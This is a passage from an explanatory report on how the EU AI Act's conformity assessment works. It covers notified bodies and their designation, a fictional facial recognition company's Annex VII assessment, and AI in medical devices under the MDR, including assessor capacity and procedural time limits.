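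The Commission must entrust the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, rather than have the AI Office carry it out. The Commission can withdraw the assignment with immediate effect if the body performs badly. The developer applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly. Because the Commission assigns the work, the developer apparently does not choose the assessor it pays, which is better than the ordinary arrangement.

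Article 75(1e) gives the Commission no alternative if no suitable notified body exists. It is also unclear who assesses facial recognition that such a developer sells to the police, because Article 43(1) assigns this assessment to the market surveillance authority and Article 75(1e) assigns it to a notified body working for the Commission.

### How a laboratory becomes a notified body

A testing laboratory applies to its country's notifying authority, the public body that designates and monitors assessors. In Spain, a draft law would give this role for Annex III systems to the Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). The national accreditation body, ENAC, would help the directorate assess and supervise applicants.

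In its application, a Spanish laboratory would describe the assessments it wants to do and the types of AI system it can handle, and attach an accreditation certificate if it had one. The directorate could put the laboratory forward only if it met the conditions in Article 31. It would then notify the Commission and the other member states, giving full details of the laboratory's activities, the types of system and the proof of competence, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure* sets out. Any of them could object within two weeks, or within two months if the laboratory had no accreditation certificate. If none did, the laboratory could take clients from anywhere in the EU.

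Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 31* page, the laboratory must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. A laboratory owned by the maker of the stadium's cameras would therefore have trouble qualifying if the maker profited from sales of the software. The laboratory, its top managers and its assessors also may not take part directly in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems.

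Assessors also may not offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. An assessor can tell a company that its software misses too many matches in poor light, but it can't then sell the company a project to fix the problem. Otherwise, it could end up certifying its own advice, and it would have a reason to find faults that it could charge to repair.

Competence is the harder condition to meet. The laboratory must have permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements. It may use subcontractors, but its own staff must be able to judge the subcontractors' work. Many specialists in facial recognition presumably work for or advise the companies that sell it, and would have to give up those ties to become assessors.

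The laboratory also needs liability insurance, unless its member state assumes liability or carries out the assessment itself. All its staff must keep what they learn confidential.

Article 31 also has a proportionality rule, which requires a notified body's procedures to take account of the provider's size, sector and structure, and the complexity of the system. Together with the duty to adjust fees for small providers, this could substantially ease the burden of assessment on a small facial recognition company, but its software would still need the same number of test images.

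### What the scope codes do

Annex XIV, which the AI Omnibus added, uses three sets of codes to list the types of system that a designation can cover. AIP codes refer to the product law that applies, AIB codes to the biometric use, and AIH codes to the technology.

To assess the stadium software, a laboratory would need codes AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. AIH 0204 excludes generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models, so if the company replaced its face-matching network with a general-purpose model that can interpret pictures, it would need a laboratory with AIH 0301. If it added a feature that detects anger in the crowd, the laboratory would also need AIB 0203, for emotion recognition.

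The codes should prevent a body with expertise only in speech software from certifying cameras. They also divide a small market. Three biometric codes and eight technology codes make 24 possible combinations, and a company needs a body that covers its own combination. One laboratory can hold many codes, but it must show competence for each.

### The assessor's client pays the bill

The stadium company chooses its notified body and pays its fees. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. A body that refuses too many certificates may lose clients to a more lenient one, possibly in another member state.

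The Act puts some limits on this. The company must declare that it hasn't filed the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another which certificates they refuse. The notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation if the body no longer meets the conditions. Jacobs and colleagues also point to accreditation, in which a non-profit public authority assesses and monitors private assessors. They work for such an authority, however, and a laboratory can seek designation under the AI Act without an accreditation certificate.

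These rules make it hard for a provider to shop around openly for an assessor that will grant a certificate. They do less to stop an assessor from giving a regular client the benefit of the doubt in a close case when no one else sees the file.

A shortage of notified bodies would weaken the conflict of interest, because a company with no other assessor available can't threaten to switch. It would have to accept the assessor's price and wait its turn.

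### How many notified bodies there are

Nannini and colleagues found that no member state had designated a notified body under the AI Act by early 2026, although the rules on designation had applied since August 2025. The Commission must keep a public list of designated bodies, with an identification number for each, according to the European Commission's *Article 35* page.

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote in May 2026 that designation could begin only after further implementing measures at EU and national level, perhaps in early 2027. It complained that legislators had let almost two years pass largely unused. If its forecast is right, the list will stay empty until some time in 2027. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the association had warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation. Its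 members would benefit from easy designation, so its warnings call for some caution.

Other evidence supports it, though. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, only nine member states had named both their notifying and their market surveillance authorities by 17 June 2026. Twelve had named some of these authorities, and six had named none. In a country without a notifying authority, a laboratory has nowhere to apply for designation. The AI Omnibus did remove one obstacle in July by supplying the codes that define what a designation covers.

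Team-NB was writing about medical devices, whose makers have until August 2028. The duties for facial recognition begin eight months earlier, on 2 December 2027. If designation starts in early 2027, laboratories will have less than a year to qualify and then assess their first clients. Medical device makers can also use bodies already designated under product law, because the Act lets those bodies assess AI in the makers' products for a transitional period. The rule doesn't cover the biometric systems in Annex III.

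### What a shortage would do to the company

In December 2027, the company might be unable to use either route. It can't use internal control if the standards are incomplete, and it can't complete the Annex VII assessment if no notified body has the right codes. Article 43 doesn't let a provider sell first and obtain the certificate later, so the company would have to wait.

The Commission could make internal control available again by adopting common specifications for the missing requirements. That would get products to market by removing the compulsory outside check in the only area of Annex III where the legislators wanted one.

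Established sellers would suffer less, because the exemption in Article 111(2) would let them keep selling their existing designs without a certificate. The stadium company therefore has a strong reason to launch before the deadline. If many companies do the same, much of the facial recognition in use in 2028 may never have had a conformity assessment.

Sellers to the police would also be better placed. Their assessor is a public authority that already exists in some form, although it may lack the staff for the work. Article 46 also lets a market surveillance authority temporarily authorise a system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. A police force looking for a kidnapped child might obtain such an authorisation, but a football club trying to keep out banned supporters probably could not.

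The company could also change its product. A gate that checks each visitor's face only against the photograph on their own season ticket, rather than against a list, needs neither a notified body nor the standards. That may be enough for many clubs. It would keep out a banned supporter who borrowed a friend's ticket, but not one who bought a ticket under a false name.

A shortage of assessors would later affect even a company that obtained its certificate in time. If its engineers found a way to reduce false matches for dark-skinned visitors, and the change counted as a substantial modification, the company would have to wait for another assessment and would keep selling the less accurate version in the meantime.

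## Facial recognition: how the assessor checks the documents and the quality system

If the stadium company launches in December 2027 without a full set of standards, and finds a notified body with the right codes, that body assesses its software under Annex VII. The text on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page is little more than a thousand words long. The AI Omnibus changed neither Annex VII nor Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation. In the examples below, the company has 40 staff and a yearly turnover of €6 million, and its largest customer admits 40,000 visitors on a match day.

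### Two applications

The company submits two applications. One is for its quality management system and contains the documentation for every element of Article 17, an account of how the company keeps the quality management system adequate and effective, a list of the AI systems it covers, and the technical documentation for each of them. The other is for the stadium software and contains that software's technical documentation again.

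The first application must include a file for every AI system on the list, so companies have a reason to keep the list short. The stadium company might also sell the season-ticket gate, for which the Act requires no technical documentation. If it developed the gate under the same quality system, then on a literal reading it would have to write a file for the gate anyway.

Annex VII gives the assessor no deadline. A club that wants the cameras working by August can't tell from the law when the certificate will arrive, so the company would have to agree a date in its contract with the notified body.

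### The audit of the quality system

The assessor decides whether the quality system meets Article 17 and sends the company its conclusions and the reasons for them. If the company follows EN 18286, the assessor starts by presuming that the system meets Article 17. In the audit, the assessor then mostly checks whether staff follow the written procedures.

The auditor can check whether the company follows its procedures by tracing a past change through the records. For example, the engineers may have lowered the match threshold, so that the software raises an alert on a weaker resemblance. The auditor can ask who wanted the change, which tests the engineers ran, who approved it and when the company corrected the instructions for clubs. If the approval is dated three weeks after the release, the company didn't wait for the approval its procedure requires. Annex VII also lets the assessor enter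 the premises where the company designs, develops and tests its software, so the auditor can ask the engineers the same questions.

A company can follow all its procedures and still choose a bad threshold, so the assessor must also examine the software's technical documentation.

### What the file must contain

Annex IV has nine points, which apply as far as they are relevant to the system.

| Point | What the company must document |
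|---|---|
| 1 | A general description: intended purpose, version, the hardware and other software it works with, the forms in which the company sells it, the user interface and the instructions for use |
| 2 | Development: methods and pre-trained components, design choices and assumptions, architecture, the origin, selection and labelling of data, human oversight, planned changes, tests with signed and dated reports, cybersecurity |
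| 3 | Operation: capabilities and limits, accuracy overall and for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, oversight measures, requirements for input data |
| 4 | Why the chosen performance metrics suit this system |
| 5 | The risk management system under Article 9 |
| 6 | Changes the company has made during the system's life |
| 7 | The harmonised standards it has applied or, without them, a detailed account of how it met each requirement |
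| 8 | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity |
| 9 | The arrangements for monitoring performance after sale, including the monitoring plan |

Point 7 will probably cause the most work in 2027, because a company without standards to follow has to explain its own solution for every requirement. Point 8 is slightly circular, because the declaration must identify a certificate that the notified body has not yet issued. The company can therefore submit only a draft declaration.

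Much of such a file is description, which an assessor can do little more than read. Accuracy figures and test reports are more useful because the assessor can try to reproduce them.

### From reading to testing

The assessor can also ask for full access to the data the company used to train, validate and test the software. The company can grant this remotely, through an interface to its own servers, so it doesn't have to send out a copy of the two million face images.

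If doubts remain, the assessor can require more evidence or tell the company to run further tests. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, the assessor must carry out adequate tests itself.

The assessor can get access to the model and its parameters only as a last resort. It must need that access to judge conformity, must have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and must give reasons for its request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. These conditions should not prevent the assessor from running the finished product. It can measure error rates without seeing the parameters by installing the software in a laboratory, showing it thousands of faces and recording the alerts. It might need the parameters if it suspected a hidden trigger, such as a printed pattern on a scarf that stops the software from recognising the wearer, because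 testing from outside would find such a trigger only by luck.

A notified body can't fine a company that refuses access, but it can withhold the certificate the company needs to sell the system. It doesn't have to prove a fault to do so, because the company has to demonstrate conformity. A company that gives a notified body misleading information in reply to a request also risks a fine under Article 99(5).

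The next three examples show how an assessor could use these powers. The company's claims and figures are invented, and the Act does not prescribe these particular tests.

### Illustration: accuracy for different groups

The company claims that its software wrongly flags fewer than one visitor in 10,000, whatever their sex, age or skin colour. In a crowd of 40,000, that would mean fewer than four false alerts per match on average. To support the claim, it submits each group's results from a test on people who are not on any ban list, along with the test logs and an explanation of how it assigned people to groups.

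An assessor should look at the size of each group before the results. If a test produces no errors among *n* people, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. To support a limit of one in 10,000, the company must therefore test about 30,000 people in every group without a false alert. If it tested 60,000 people but only 1,500 of them were dark-skinned women, having no false alerts among those women would show only that their error rate is below one in 500, which is twenty times the limit the company claims. The assessor can calculate this and then require a larger test for that group.

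The assessor can also compare the test photographs with the training photographs, because a model may do better on people whose photographs it was trained on. It can also send volunteers through a real gate at night, in the rain, wearing hats and scarves. A hundred volunteers per group are far too few to check the rate of false alerts, but they can show whether the software misses people on the list. If it recognised 95 of the 100, its true recognition rate for that group would probably lie between 89% and 98%, so the test would not reveal small differences between groups.

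Article 4a bans sharing sensitive data such as the ethnicity labels, but Annex VII grants the assessor full access to test data. The Act does not specify which rule prevails. The assessor could avoid this conflict by writing its own analysis program, watching the company run it and taking away only the error rates. It would then have to trust that the company had labelled people correctly.

### Illustration: where the photographs came from

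Article 10 requires providers to address where their data came from and, for personal data, why they were first collected. The company claims that all two million of its training photographs show adults who agreed to the use of their images for facial recognition. Its evidence would be the contract with the broker, the wording of the consent form, and an index linking each photograph to a source and a date.

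The assessor can draw 300 photographs at random and ask the company to trace each one to its source. If 1% of the photographs had no traceable source, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The assessor has to draw the sample because the company would naturally choose photographs with good records.

The broker in the earlier example kept poor records, so this test would probably fail within the first few dozen photographs. Even if the assessor can trace a photograph to a consent form, someone may have made the form up. The assessor could ask the broker to contact some of the people photographed, but that would be slow. Good records also don't make the data suitable. Software trained on two million passport-style portraits with perfect paperwork could still learn little about faces in a crowd at a turnstile.

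If the training data don't meet the requirement, the assessor must explain in its refusal what was wrong with them, and the company must retrain the software before it can apply for a new assessment. This is expensive because the company would have to buy new photographs and repeat most of its tests.

### Illustration: human oversight

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The only exceptions are for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A football club therefore cannot rely on a single steward. The company claims that its software keeps a match "unconfirmed" until two stewards have approved it from separate accounts. Its evidence would be screen designs, instructions for clubs, training material and results from a trial at a football match.

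An assessor could begin by trying to approve a match twice from the same account. It could then simulate a match day with 100 alerts, 20 of them false, and count how many of the false ones both stewards confirm. If the screen shows the second steward the first one's answer before the second decides, the two will probably agree more often than they should, and a reader of the file could easily miss the problem. Article 12(3) requires the software to log who verified each match, so the assessor can compare the log with what the stewards did.

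The people in this simulation know that someone is watching, but a club's own stewards may approve whatever appears on the screen when kick-off is five minutes away and there is a queue behind the gate. The club is responsible for training and supervising its stewards, and the notified body has no power over the club.

### A catalogue of possible checks

Notified bodies don't yet have an agreed list of such checks. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), from research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, propose one. They first group the Act's obligations under eleven headings. Seven come from the ethics guidelines of an expert group set up by the Commission, and the other four cover quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They then divide the headings into 48 smaller requirements and attach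 66 verification activities, taken from sources including standards, an auditors' manual, EU data protection law and the scientific literature.

They classify each activity by type and target. An activity is either a control, which concerns procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. The target is the part of the lifecycle the assessor examines: the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. For the stadium software, checking whether the model's confidence scores match its real performance would be a test of the model. Checking that a steward can override the software would be a control on the processes and the final product.

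A count of their tables gives 13 tests and 53 controls.

| Heading in the mapping | Activities | Of which tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 7 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 9 | 1 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 5 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 3 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
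| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 9 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 5 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |

Four headings have no tests. For accountability and quality management this is hard to avoid, because no measurement can show whether a company has made the right manager responsible. Risk management has only one test, for monitoring after sale, and much of the rest is judgement, such as whether a remaining risk is acceptable. But human oversight and record-keeping are easier to test than the table suggests. Although the researchers classify these activities as controls, an assessor can test oversight by pressing the override button or planting false matches, and record-keeping by triggering an alert and looking for it in the log.

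The opposite problem affects some of the 13 tests. For adversarial testing, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, the assessor need only "examine whether" someone conducts it. An assessor could confirm this from the company's own reports without ever running the software. The mapping also sets no pass marks. Buscemi and colleagues describe it as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and some entries go further than the Act. One is an independent ethics committee or officer, but a notified body could not refuse a company a certificate for lacking both.

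The researchers tried the mapping on a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on networks inside vehicles. The resulting table lists both work that engineers had done, such as exposing the system to synthetic attacks, and work that remained, such as writing a datasheet for the training data. It shows that the mapping can organise an assessment, but the trial didn't examine whether an assessor who used it would catch a bad system.

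### The draft standard on conformity assessment

A European standard should eventually give companies and assessors a common procedure. DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework* says the draft, prEN 18285, sets out processes for both internal control and assessment by a notified body, and is intended for providers preparing for or conducting an assessment. StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* page instead gives the main readers as those who develop and run certification schemes. Genorma's *AI Conformity assessment framework* gives the same description for the project as approved in October 2024, so DIN's wording is probably later. The standard's intended readership seems to have shifted from assessors towards the companies they assess.

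The stadium company would have a sequence of steps it could prepare in advance, and might argue less with its assessor about what to submit. It would not learn how accurate its software has to be. Separate drafts cover bias and the accuracy of computer vision, and Portail Qualité listed both, along with prEN 18285, as under development in July 2026.

In mid-November 2026, DIN still listed prEN 18285 as a project with no date for a public enquiry. If it moves at the pace of EN 18286, the Commission could cite it in late 2027 at the earliest, about when the first facial recognition companies need their certificates. Until then, assessors can consult CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report that reviews existing methods and tools for assessing AI.

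### Limits on what the assessor may ask

Annex VII grants access to data only "where relevant, and limited to what is necessary" for the assessor's tasks. An assessor that doubts the error rate for one group can ask for that group's test images and results, but would struggle to justify copying all two million training photographs if a sample would do. The conditions for access to the model apply the same principle more strictly. Both limits follow the part of the proportionality test that calls for the least onerous suitable measure.

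However, an assessor often can't know what it needs until it has looked. The check on the 300 photographs works only if the assessor can draw them from the complete index. Access to the whole index must therefore count as necessary, even if the assessor opens few of the photographs.

Article 78 requires notified bodies to protect trade secrets and source code. The public can see a scanned copy of the certificate in the EU database, but supporters who want to know how often the software confuses people like them have no right to the assessor's test results. The notifying authority can still review the assessor's work, because Article 34(3) lets it demand the assessor's documentation, including what the company supplied.

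Besides the proportionality rule in Article 31, Article 34(2) requires notified bodies to avoid unnecessary burdens and to pay particular attention to keeping down paperwork and costs for micro and small enterprises. The stadium company, with 40 staff and a turnover of €6 million, is a small enterprise, defined as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet total of at most €10 million. The AI Omnibus did not extend this particular attention to medium-sized companies or small mid-caps, although an assessor must still consider their size.

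For the stadium company, the assessor might hold some interviews by video and accept test reports in the format the engineers already use. The assessor can't accept fewer test faces than an accuracy claim requires, but a small company could save more by claiming a lower level of accuracy. Testing a claim of at most one false alert per 1,000 visitors requires only about 3,000 people per group. That limit would also allow up to 40 false alerts per match, and the assessor would have to decide whether this is still an "appropriate level" of accuracy.

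### The certificate or the refusal

If the software meets the requirements, the assessor must issue a certificate. It names the company, identifies the system, and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions. A sensible condition would be a limit on the length of the ban list, because if the company tested its software with 500 names and a club loaded 5,000, the number of false alerts could rise about tenfold.

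If the software fails the assessment, the assessor must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against the assessor's decisions. The company can also correct the fault and apply again.

A certificate for an Annex III system is valid for at most four years, compared with five for AI in Annex I products. After a reassessment, the assessor can extend an Annex III certificate by up to four years at a time. One issued in December 2027 would therefore expire by December 2031 unless the assessor extended it.

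If the assessor finds earlier that the software no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline the assessor sets. Article 44(3) requires the assessor to take account of proportionality. For example, if the software began to fail only with one type of camera, excluding that camera from the certificate would be more proportionate than withdrawing the certificate altogether.

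### When a change needs a new assessment

Under internal control, a provider judges for itself whether an update is a substantial modification. A company with a certificate must instead tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect the software's compliance or its intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to require a new conformity assessment or to assess only the change and add a supplement to the certificate. The company must also report planned changes to its quality system or to the list of AI systems that the quality system covers.

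Changing the colour of the alert screen would normally need no notice. Adding a feature that looks for missing children would change the intended purpose, so it would need a new assessment. Retraining is harder to classify because nobody can tell what effect it has had without testing every group again. New training data might halve the false alerts for dark-skinned visitors but slightly increase them for elderly people.

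Article 43(4), reproduced in the conformity assessment guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), requires a new assessment after any substantial modification, even if only the current deployer will keep using the system. For systems that keep learning after sale, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Planned changes to other systems can also be exempt, because under Article 3(23) a change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment.

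The stadium company should therefore plan its retraining before it applies. It could write in the file that it will retrain the model every six months with photographs from the same kinds of sources, and release the new version only if no group's error rate has risen. If the assessor accepts the plan, the company can improve the software without repeating the whole procedure each time. A vague plan, such as "the company will update the model as needed", should not have that effect, because it describes no specific changes for the assessor to check.

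Many small changes can also add up. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario suggests that a system remains the same only while its function, the commitments that define its proper functioning, and the degree to which it meets them stay unchanged.

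Applied strictly to the stadium software, that test would count an improvement as a break, just as it would a decline. The Act is less strict. Under it, a modification is substantial only if it affects compliance or alters the purpose, but the Act leaves unclear whether an improvement "affects" compliance. The proposal is still useful because it compares the system with the one the assessor approved. An assessor that compares each version only with the previous one could approve ten harmless updates and end up with software it would have refused at the start.

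A similar question arises when a company sells several versions at once. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test of its own for whether two versions are the same system. If one club has new cameras and another has cameras from 2015, the company should make sure the certificate lists both types of camera.

### Periodic audits

After certification, the notified body must audit the company periodically to check that it still maintains and applies its quality system, and must give the company a report. Annex VII doesn't specify how often. During these audits, the assessor may also test the certified software again.

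The audits would be a good time to compare the original file with the system's performance in use. By 2029 the company should have records from several hundred matches, including the alerts that stewards rejected. If it promised fewer than four false alerts per match and the logs show fifteen, the assessor has evidence that no laboratory test could have provided. The logs can still undercount false alerts, because any that a steward approves by mistake are recorded as correct.

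### Can bad software pass?

Critics can object that most of this is still paperwork and that a company with a good technical writer could get a certificate for bad software. The PIP breast implant scandal supports them. PIP, a French company, used industrial silicone in its implants for years while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland audited its quality system. The auditors announced their visits and did not check the business records, which could have revealed the fraud. In its 2017 *Schmitt* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect such records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices, but Annex VII of the AI Act does not mention them.

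An honest developer can also produce a misleading file, like the one for the RIOT emotion recognition model, which reported mainly accuracy. But Annex IV requires accuracy figures for specific groups and an explanation of why the metrics are suitable, so an alert assessor would have noticed what was missing from the RIOT file. An assessor can also compare the intended purpose with the test conditions. If the company sells software for evening matches and all its test photographs show people in daylight, the assessor can see the gap without running the software. With access to the data, the assessor can find other faults, such as test photographs that also appear in the training set.

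The objection is strongest when the file is complete and plausible but wrong. The assessor must carry out its own tests only if the company's tests don't satisfy it, so a convincing report makes an independent test less likely. A company that pays the assessor by the day is also unlikely to ask for one. Requiring every notified body to run the same standard set of faces through every system would solve much of this problem at a modest cost per assessment, but Annex VII does not do so. Under the current wording, stadium software could keep its certificate for the full four years without the assessor ever having run it.

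## AI in medical devices and machinery: assessment under product law

A company that sells software for finding signs of breast cancer in mammograms needs a notified body under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, whether or not the software uses AI. Following a full set of standards would not remove that need, though it may for a maker of facial recognition. The AI Act adds its own requirements to the MDR assessment.

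In the examples below, a fictional company with 60 staff sells software that marks suspicious areas on each mammogram and gives the radiologist a score for the likelihood of cancer.

### From device class to high-risk AI

The MDR sorts devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, according to the harm they could do. Manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves, but need a notified body for the other three classes. Rule 11 in Annex VIII covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

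A missed tumour can grow until the next screening, and a false alarm can lead to surgery, so class IIb is the lowest class the company could plausibly claim. A notified body might insist on class III because a missed tumour can be fatal.

Whether the mammogram software falls in class IIb or III makes no difference under the AI Act. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require an outside assessment of the product. The mammogram software meets both conditions, while a class I app that suggests breathing exercises would fail the second.

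The device class therefore determines whether the AI is high-risk, and the AI's high-risk status never changes the device class. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, two bodies of national representatives, confirmed this in joint guidance in June 2025 (MDCG 2025-6). The guidance still helps explain how the two laws fit together, but it predates the AI Omnibus.

Under certain conditions, the MDR exempts devices that a hospital makes for its own patients from notified body assessment. If a hospital wrote the same mammogram software for its own use, the software would therefore not be high-risk under Article 6(1), even though it would miss the same tumours.

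### When AI inside a product is a safety component

The company doesn't have to ask whether its mammogram software is a safety component, because the software is itself a medical device. The manufacturer of a mammography machine has to ask this about each AI function it builds into the machine.

The AI Omnibus rewrote the definition because, according to recital 7, the old one risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. But under Article 6(1b), such a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

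Suppose the machine has three AI functions. The first suggests appointment times, which is not a safety component because it serves efficiency. The second limits the pressure of the plate that compresses the breast, so its purpose makes it a safety component. The third removes noise from the images. If it could erase a small tumour from the picture, Article 6(1b) makes it a safety component even if the manufacturer describes its purpose as performance optimisation.

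Article 6(1c) also excludes a product's AI from the high-risk class under Article 6(1) if the product needs an outside assessment only because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference.

### One assessment for two laws

Under Article 43(3), the company follows the MDR's procedure, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The same notified body can check compliance with both laws. The company can add the AI Act's quality management duties to the quality system it already runs under the MDR, keep one set of technical documentation and sign one declaration of conformity.

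The AI Omnibus also applies more of Annex VII to products. The 2024 text applied only parts of it, such as the assessor's access to training data and power to demand more tests. The amended text adds assessment of the quality system and periodic audits after certification. It still leaves out the Annex VII rule on changes to a certified system, so companies report updates under the MDR's own rules.

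The AI requirements can add to a medical assessment by revealing weaknesses that an average hides. Suppose a company tests its breast cancer detection software on 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. The software finds 54 of the 60 cancers, or 90%. But it finds only three of the six cancers in women with very dense breast tissue, compared with 51 of the 54 in the other women.

The MDR already requires clinical evidence for the intended patients, so a careful assessor might ask about dense tissue under that law alone. Article 10 of the AI Act also requires the company to consider whether its training data represent the people on whom hospitals will use the software, and the assessor can demand the data to check. With only six dense-tissue cases, the true detection rate could lie between about 12% and 88%, so the assessor should ask for more images before drawing a conclusion.

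The product procedure also takes precedence when a system appears in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage, the use in Ferrario's example of a changing hospital system. A provider would normally assess a triage system through internal control, but if the software is also a class IIa device, the provider must follow the MDR and use a notified body.

Merging the two assessments is a simple application of proportionality. A second audit of the same quality system would take up the company's time and money without protecting patients any better, so it would fail the test of necessity.

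### High-risk does not always mean a notified body

Where product law lets a manufacturer choose a procedure based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that choice even if the product contains high-risk AI. In recital 20 of the AI Omnibus, EU legislators reject the common reading of Article 6(1) that, because outside assessment is part of the definition, every high-risk product must go to a notified body.

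The Toy Safety Directive, for example, lets manufacturers assess their own toys if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements. A company might build a children's ride-on car that uses AI to brake before obstacles. It can assess the car itself only if it has followed both the toy standards and either harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications for all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

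A sentence in Article 43(3) seems to contradict this by providing that manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment "only because" a product includes high-risk AI. A toymaker with no AI standards to follow could argue that it may assess itself, since only the AI would prevent it from doing so. That reading would make the condition about AI standards meaningless, so a court would probably reject it. The sentence more likely means that the high-risk label alone doesn't rule out self-assessment.

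For now the toymaker would need a notified body, because the only finished AI standard deals with quality management. The mammogram company would need one even if the full set of standards were finished, because the MDR does not let makers of class IIb or III software avoid a notified body by following standards.

### Who may assess the AI in the meantime

Notified bodies for medical devices need a separate designation under the AI Act. Until they receive it, Article 43(3) lets those already designated under product law assess compliance with the AI requirements. The authority that designated them must already have checked that they meet the AI Act's main conditions on independence and competence, so a body with long experience of hip implants but no AI specialists should not pass.

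These bodies must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. According to recital 18, the power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would then end about six months before the AI duties for medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, and would help only manufacturers who wanted an early assessment. But the article itself sets a deadline for applying and no end date for the power. Since a recital can't override an article, a body that applies on time can argue that it may continue until the authority decides.

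The AI Omnibus is meant to make the application easier. A laboratory can submit a single application for both designations and go through one assessment, usually with the authority it already knows. A body with designations for several kinds of product also applies only once, and it can reuse documents and certificates from its earlier designations.

Article 28(8) allows a single application only where the product law also provides for one. If the legislators do not add the procedure to the MDR, device assessors may still have to make two applications, although they could reuse much of the paperwork.

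### Time, cost and capacity

Medical devices show what can happen when the law requires more outside assessment than assessors can deliver. The MDR brought stricter checks, and older devices needed new certificates by May 2024. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. That year, manufacturers told their European trade association that certification took 13 to 18 months on average. In March 2023, the legislators moved the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device.

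A later evaluation found that the rules had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). Small companies are the least able to absorb such costs, and about 90% of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology companies are SMEs, according to the European Commission.

The European Association of Nuclear Medicine's *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) describes certification as too complex, slow and expensive, especially for software and devices that hospitals make themselves. The association wants notified bodies to have more capacity. Its general support for strict rules makes the complaint more credible, but many of its members also develop such software.

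Alexey Shiryaev, who directs medical device certification at the notified body DNV, told Medical Device Network that the AI requirements come when capacity is "already stretched" and standards are still emerging. Under the current dates, the AI duties begin five months before the last deadline for older devices, so makers of AI devices and makers of older devices may have to compete for the same assessors.

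The European Commission has responded with binding time limits in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026). The regulation applies from 25 February 2027, but the limits for a first certificate do not affect contracts signed before that date. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *EU Implements New Rules On Uniform Procedural Requirements For Notified Body Assessments* (2026) lists the maximum time for each step.

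| Step | First certificate | Change to a certified device or quality system |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the application or planned change | 30 days, including signing the contract | 30 days |
| Audit of the quality system | 120 days | Up to 90 days for all further checks |
| Verification of the product | 90 days | Included in the 90 days above |
| Decision and certificate | 20 days | 20 days |

If the steps follow one another, the time limits add up to 260 days for a first certificate and 140 for a change. The wait can be longer, because the limits don't count time when the manufacturer is answering questions or correcting faults, or when another authority is preparing an opinion. A notified body that asks many questions can take a year and a half without exceeding the limits.

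The cost rules may help the mammogram company more. A notified body must base its quotation on standard information from the manufacturer, explain what the price covers and warn the manufacturer before costs rise more than 10% above the estimate. For contracts made after 25 May 2027, it must also track how long its assessments take and what they cost, and report these figures every year from 2028. As Arnold & Porter points out, manufacturers will be able to use the figures to compare notified bodies. Manufacturers might choose the quickest and cheapest, which would reward a notified body for asking fewer questions.

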